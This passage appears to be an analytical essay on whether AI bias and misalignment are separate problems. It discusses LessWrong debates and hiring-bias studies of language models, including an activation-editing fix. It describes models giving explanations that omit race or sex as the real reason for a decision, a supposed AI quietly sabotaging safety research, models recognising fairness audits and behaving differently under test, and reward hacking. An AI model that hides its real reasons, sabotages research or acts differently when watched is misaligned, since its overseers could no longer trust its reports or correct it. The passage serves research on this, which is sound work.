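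For bias, the answer probably depends on the system. A simple credit model is more like the car, since it has no hidden knowledge of its own unfairness. A language model that rejects an applicant because of race and then gives a respectable reason is closer to what worried Christiano, and researchers have since tested safety tools on cases like that. But no tool is enough by itself, because someone has to decide what counts as a fault. Casper assumes this has already been done when using the word "bug". A tool could show that a parole system wrongly flags harmless people in A four times as often as in B, but the people running the system might reply that their flags are equally reliable in both and that nothing needs fixing.

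Some commenters on Casper's post were more concerned with reputation. One advised safety researchers to keep their distance from "AI bias people", arguing that the engineers building AI saw most people who worked on near-term harms as scolds and culture warriors, and might trust researchers who stood apart. Another replied that many engineers care about at least some ethical problems, and that people in research labs often see tactical distancing as "vaguely dishonest or overly political". This commenter thought it better to agree with good work and disagree with bad work, whoever did it. The first commenter accepted the principle but thought many concerns about bias were intellectually weak, so honest criticism would divide the two camps anyway.

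If the first commenter was right about the engineers, that would show only that association with one group has drawbacks, not that bias and misalignment are different problems. A deep-learning researcher in the same discussion criticized the other group, saying that the safety community's cliquish and dismissive manner discouraged people from joining it. Casper also qualified the title of his post. When a reader objected that his three reasons did not show that the fields were the same, he said that by "separate" he had meant "disjoint", and that he pictured two circles with substantial overlap.

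### Different problems and less urgent ones

Another objection to Casper was that near-term harms matter less "for the standard ITN reasons". ITN stands for importance (how large a problem is), tractability (how easily extra work would reduce it) and neglectedness (how few people are already working on it), the criteria effective altruists use to compare causes. The objection is about priorities, and it doesn't depend on whether bias and misalignment are the same sort of failure. Piper, for example, thought they were much the same problem but that one was terrifyingly larger. Two unrelated problems could also be equally urgent. The EA Forum objection that bias is bounded, unlike misalignment, is also at least partly about size.

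An exchange in the comments on a review of 2018 alignment research, written for donors and posted on the EA Forum, shows how easily people confuse the claim that bias is a low priority with the claim that it is not a problem. The reviewer wrote that most discussion of bias came from people annoyed that machine-learning systems learned from data instead of from those people's moral views. One reader objected that this was very dismissive. A second asked whether anyone had produced even a rough estimate showing that bias was large and tractable enough to deserve a closer look. This reader considered bias a bad problem that somebody should work on, but one that already gets plenty of attention outside effective altruism. The first reader replied that they were not asking effective altruists to make bias a priority, but had objected to the suggestion that "bias isn't a problem at all".

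The first reader was right to object, because the parole example shows that a tool can learn everything that can be learned from the data and still leave its designers with a moral choice. The second reader's argument was reasonable in 2018, but it depends on how much attention each problem receives, and that has changed. Among the conference papers that Silva and Oduro sorted for *Whose Safety?* (2026), safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025. Bias may still receive more money or press coverage, but nobody can now assume that it does.

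The LessWrong post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* lists several replies to people who make the complaint in its title. One is that laws already cover current harms, while few regulations deal with extinction. Another is that a sudden leap in AI abilities is more urgent than bias and discrimination. The first reply argues that extinction risk is neglected, but it is weaker than it looks, because a law against discrimination does not specify which of two incompatible measures of fairness a lender must meet. The second depends on how soon such a leap might come.

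AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, distinguishes the two claims better than most. Its collection of answers titled *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* calls bias a real issue that deserves attention and says that interpretability research is useful against both bias and existential risk. The site focuses on existential risk because its writers believe the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) are "both imminent and of the greatest importance". It also repeats a comparison by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who asked whether we should ignore future rises in sea level because climate change is already causing droughts.

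The comparison is a better argument for treating the problems together than for treating them separately, because droughts and rising seas have a common cause and cutting emissions reduces both. Bengio seems to mean it that way. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he uses it to answer the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present injustice, and he adds that discrimination and bias "belong to the larger concern about alignment". He also sees a great overlap in the regulation, audits and tests that both kinds of harm require, where Christiano sees large differences. Part of their disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Bengio's use of the word includes whether companies' goals fit the needs of society, a question Christiano leaves to legislators and customers.

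In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, written to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue against campaigning on more familiar AI problems in the hope of leading politicians gradually to the subject of superintelligence. Their examples are job loss, deepfakes, bioterrorism and the water that data centres use, but the reasoning would apply to bias as well. They don't deny that these problems are real, and they allow some overlap with the problem of superintelligence, but they call the solutions "quite different". They also think that people notice when a campaigner is hiding the real concern, and Soares reports that elected officials have responded better to frank talk about superintelligence.

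Yudkowsky had once been harsher. In a remark preserved in *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, he predicted that "ethical" discussion of AI would do more harm than good by distracting people from the technical work that determines whether things turn out well. He was responding to news of academic courses on AI's social and ethical challenges, not to research on bias. Ethicists make a similar complaint about safety researchers. He said the ethics of building bridges is to stop them falling down and killing people. That is true but incomplete, because engineers who build a sound bridge have not settled where it should go or who may cross it.

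Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that time is short, citing heads of AI labs who said that AI could outperform human AI researchers within one to four years. This is their reason for urgency, and it is separate from their claim that superintelligence needs its own solutions. Someone who expected superintelligence to take another fifty years could accept that claim and still choose to work on biased lending first.

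## Bias as a test case for alignment research

Casper had argued that tools for finding hidden misalignment would also find other faults. In June 2025, Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic applied such a tool to hiring bias in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models 111 real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the names, which suggested a Black or white man or woman, so any consistent difference in interview rates had to come from race or sex.

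They tested three commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). In one condition they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected almost everyone when told to be selective. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

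In a plain setting copied from earlier studies, the warnings seemed to work, and the models treated the groups almost alike. Then Karvonen and Marks added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. Mistral's gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2 percentage points to 11. With details from Meta, the commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap, averaged over the four warnings, was about 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps between the sexes were generally smaller.

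The gaps were hard to predict. When the commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap in the Meta setting vanished, but it came back when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates. Removing phrases that might have caused the gap, such as "people from all backgrounds", from Meta's description left it about the same size. A LessWrong reader suggested that the models were imitating the biased screening software they associated with such a company. One of the researchers found this plausible but could not explain why the top 10% limit would make the gap larger.

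Another reader objected that the prompts barely described the job, although real advertisements consist mostly of job description. The researchers agreed. Their résumés covered such a wide range of skills that few would have suited any single job.

### Removing race and sex while the model runs

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and a concept such as a candidate's sex often corresponds to a direction in that space. Karvonen and Marks looked for the directions that encode race and sex.

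They began with a set of invented decision scenarios, not the résumés. At each layer they averaged the model's activations over the texts about white people, did the same for the texts about Black people, and subtracted one average from the other. They divided each number in the result by how much it normally varies and scaled the whole to a length of one, which gave them a direction for race. Next they measured where the two averages lay along this direction and took the midpoint. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to that midpoint, at every layer and every word:

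new activations = old activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose the texts about white people average 4 along the race direction and those about Black people average 2, so the midpoint is 3. For a résumé at 3.8 the procedure subtracts 0.8, and for one at 1.9 it adds 1.1. Both end up at 3, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell them apart. The procedure for sex is the same. Setting the position to zero is simpler, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

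The edit usually cut the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5, in settings where the warnings had failed. Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and signalled race through an alumni group at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white university (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit reduced that gap too. That reduction is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and were not just judging its prestige.

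The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma-3 models.

The comparison with prompting has limits. The researchers tried the edit only on the four open models, since it requires access to activations that customers of a commercial model do not normally have. They did not test fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour), although they suggested in their LessWrong post that it might not carry over to new situations. When a reader asked about this, they replied that the invented scenarios might not work as training data, because the models already treated the groups alike in them, leaving nothing to correct. Fine-tuning on harder examples might have done as well as the edit.

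The result supports Casper's view that researchers can reuse a technique that compares activations across contrasting inputs. But the technique worked here because the researchers knew what to remove and could easily label examples of it. Someone looking for an unknown goal inside a model has no such labels. The LessWrong post acknowledged this and added that interpretability methods have often done worse than prompting on other problems.

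### Reasons the models left out

Safety researchers were more interested in how the models explained their decisions. Many of them hope to supervise AI by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. That fails if the chain of thought is unfaithful, meaning it leaves out what drove the answer. Earlier tests of faithfulness planted a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and checked whether a model that switched to B mentioned the hint. The rate was often only 20–40%. But the set-up is artificial, and there is little reason for a model to omit a professor's opinion.

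Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment did not need a planted hint. They examined more than 1,000 responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, and none gave race or sex as a reason. They also looked closely at 63 résumés on which changing the name had changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and found no acknowledgement of the name's effect.

The hiring result does not show that the models were hiding anything. The researchers said it was unclear whether a model "knows" that it is biased. Screening a résumé is easy enough that a model can settle on an answer before it writes anything and then produce a justification. A plan to escape from a data centre might require written steps that a monitor could catch, but an AI might not need them to sabotage safety research, since it could choose poor settings for an experiment. The hiring result is therefore a warning about decisions that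 need little reasoning, but weaker evidence about long plans.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) studied a case outside hiring in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes gave plausible arguments for answers that contradicted each other.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), the main follow-up to the hiring study, automated the search for unstated biases. A language model reads a few applications, suggests features that might affect a decision, and writes pairs of applications that differ in one feature. A feature counts as an unstated bias if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The researchers tested seven models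 on three tasks: hiring (with the résumés from the earlier study), loans and university admissions. The unstated biases they found on sex always favoured women, and those on race or ethnicity always favoured minorities. The gaps in hiring were 3 to 5 points, smaller than in the 2025 study.

Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the debt as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other, and did not mention religion in either assessment.

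Arcuschin and colleagues, however, discarded many results because the models mentioned the feature being tested too often. On one test of race, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok was open about race but not neutral, since it sometimes counted an applicant's background as a point in favour of admission. The 2025 study's finding that models never mentioned such features therefore applies to those models on that task, not to language models in general.

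Bias in a model's reasoning is a poor predictor of bias in its answers. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* compared the two in five models and found a correlation below 0.6 in most cases.

Reasoning does not reliably remove bias either. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), Pearman, Osborne and colleagues asked five open models questions about men and women that could not be answered from the information given, so the correct response was always some version of "cannot be determined". Telling the models to think step by step raised one Llama model's score on one set of questions from 43% to 76%, but lowered the score of QwQ, a model trained to reason, from 85% to 68% on another. When the models guessed, they mostly followed traditional stereotypes, so not all of their biases run in the direction the hiring studies found.

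Pearman and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether it would give a stereotyped answer. The classifiers usually succeeded, whether or not the model reasoned step by step, and the team concluded that the bias remained inside the model. This is weaker evidence than that of the hiring study, in which Karvonen and Marks changed the activations and saw the decisions change. The classifiers' success shows only that the activations contain information about the coming answer.

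### Newer models and other audits

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of invented candidates each. The candidates in each pair were identical except for their names. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. None of the 13 later models favoured white names, and seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, even after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no gap on race or sex. The models had to answer in one word, so the study provides no evidence on faithfulness. One LessWrong reader had suspected that the warnings against discrimination were pushing the models towards minority candidates. Gao, Jiang and Yan used no such warnings and still found gaps in that direction, though smaller ones.

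Later in 2026, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* reported that no model it covered showed a gap between Black and white candidates in hiring that survived statistical correction, but the models often recognised the test. When the models were asked to classify what they had been shown, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the undisguised version as a fairness test every time, a disguised version 48% of the time, and a single application 10% of the time. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) cites evidence that models change their behaviour when they detect an audit. Christiano had worried about a more dangerous form of this behaviour. Sonnet 5's recognition of the test does not prove that it behaved better as a result, but it makes a clean result less reassuring.

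Measured bias also depends on how the question is asked. *FairFund-Bench* describes an earlier audit in which two models favoured women when choosing among candidates but offered them lower salaries than equally qualified men. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes another, with 14.8 million prompts, in which even the direction of bias depended on how the researchers signalled a person's group.

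Real hiring may show a different pattern. Stanford Report's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) describes an analysis of 4 million applications in which an AI screening tool recommended white candidates at higher rates than Black and Asian candidates for many jobs. Real applicants differ in more than their names, so these gaps are not directly comparable with those between identical résumés. But they are a good reason not to assume that AI hiring tools now generally favour minorities.

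### Whether the developers wanted it

The LessWrong post presented the experiment as a realistic model of misalignment partly because AI companies had worked hard to remove race and sex bias. One commenter doubted that the result went against the companies' wishes. The commenter argued that most of the pressure on them comes from left-leaning academics and reporters, so a model that leans slightly against white men is unlikely to cause the scandal they fear most. If the model also never mentions this bias, it is close to ideal for public relations. The commenter did not think the companies had planned this, but saw little incentive for them to change it, and so thought researchers could learn less about faithfulness from the case than the post claimed.

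One of the study's authors replied, evidently Marks, since the comment mentions both "our paper" and Anthropic. He guessed that models lean left by default because they learn to write like educated people on the internet, and that most of the companies' corrections push them to the right. He thought developers would probably choose exact neutrality if they could achieve it, but might otherwise prefer to err on the left. He asked readers not to treat this as strong evidence about Anthropic. He was also surprised that Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had disagreed that the labs had made a substantial effort on race and sex bias.

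Another commenter called the result an overcorrection, saying that the companies had expected their training data to favour white men and pushed against it, but with methods too crude to stop at neutral. The commenter pointed out that discrimination in either direction remains illegal in many countries, and argued that companies care more about legal liability than about ideology.

The change of direction that Gao and colleagues found after 2023 fits this account. They suggest that it came from post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* reports the same suspicion about another study, in which models rated women and people of colour above white men. But Gao's team had only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after post-training. That comparison would help to distinguish an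 overcorrection from the default lean that Marks described.

If the companies wanted neutral screening, the models did not do what their designers wanted and were therefore misaligned in Christiano's sense. If the companies were content with the gap, the models were aligned and discriminatory. Alexander's argument that companies cannot control their products also applies only if a company tried to control its product and failed.

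Employers, like developers, have intentions for how a model behaves. Every prompt in the experiment told the model not to discriminate, but in the realistic settings the models discriminated anyway. If a developer privately liked that outcome, its model would be doing what the developer wanted but violating the employer's instructions. The finding that the models' reasoning was unfaithful holds whether or not the developer wanted the bias, because the explanations left out something that had changed the decision.

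### A charge of selective interest

In another LessWrong thread from 2025, a contributor complained that people on the forum looked down on bias research for studying the wrong kind of misalignment. The contributor compared it with research on reward hacking in video games, in which a system scores points in ways its designers did not intend, as the boat in CoastRunners did. Both kinds of research show that models pick up unintended priorities in training, and understanding how that happens should help with more dangerous cases. The comparison works well for bias that developers tried to prevent. It is weaker for the hiring result, because the boat's designers plainly wanted it to race, while people disagree about what the AI companies wanted.

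One reply was that the public already worries about bias roughly as much as it should, and that people may reasonably avoid such a politically polarised subject. These are reasons not to campaign about bias, but they don't answer the contributor's point, because researchers can still learn something about training from a problem that already gets enough public attention.

Another reply described LessWrong as "very white" and accused the forum of going from sarcastic dismissal of model bias to great interest in it once newer models began to disfavour white people. A non-white participant with a background in AI ethics thought it sad that people worry about bias only "the moment it affects them".

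The accusation is an opinion about motives, and nobody in the thread supported it with a count of posts or any other measure. The timing is consistent with it, but also with the simpler explanation that safety researchers gained a new professional reason to study bias when models began writing out their reasoning. Before the hiring study, one LessWrong reviewer of Christian's book had also discussed the unequal arrests of Black marijuana users, and Casper had urged safety researchers to work on bias. The models' failure to mention bias in their explanations would have mattered just as much to research on faithfulness if the gaps had favoured white men. The accusation would therefore be easier to judge if LessWrong had received an equally striking study with that result.
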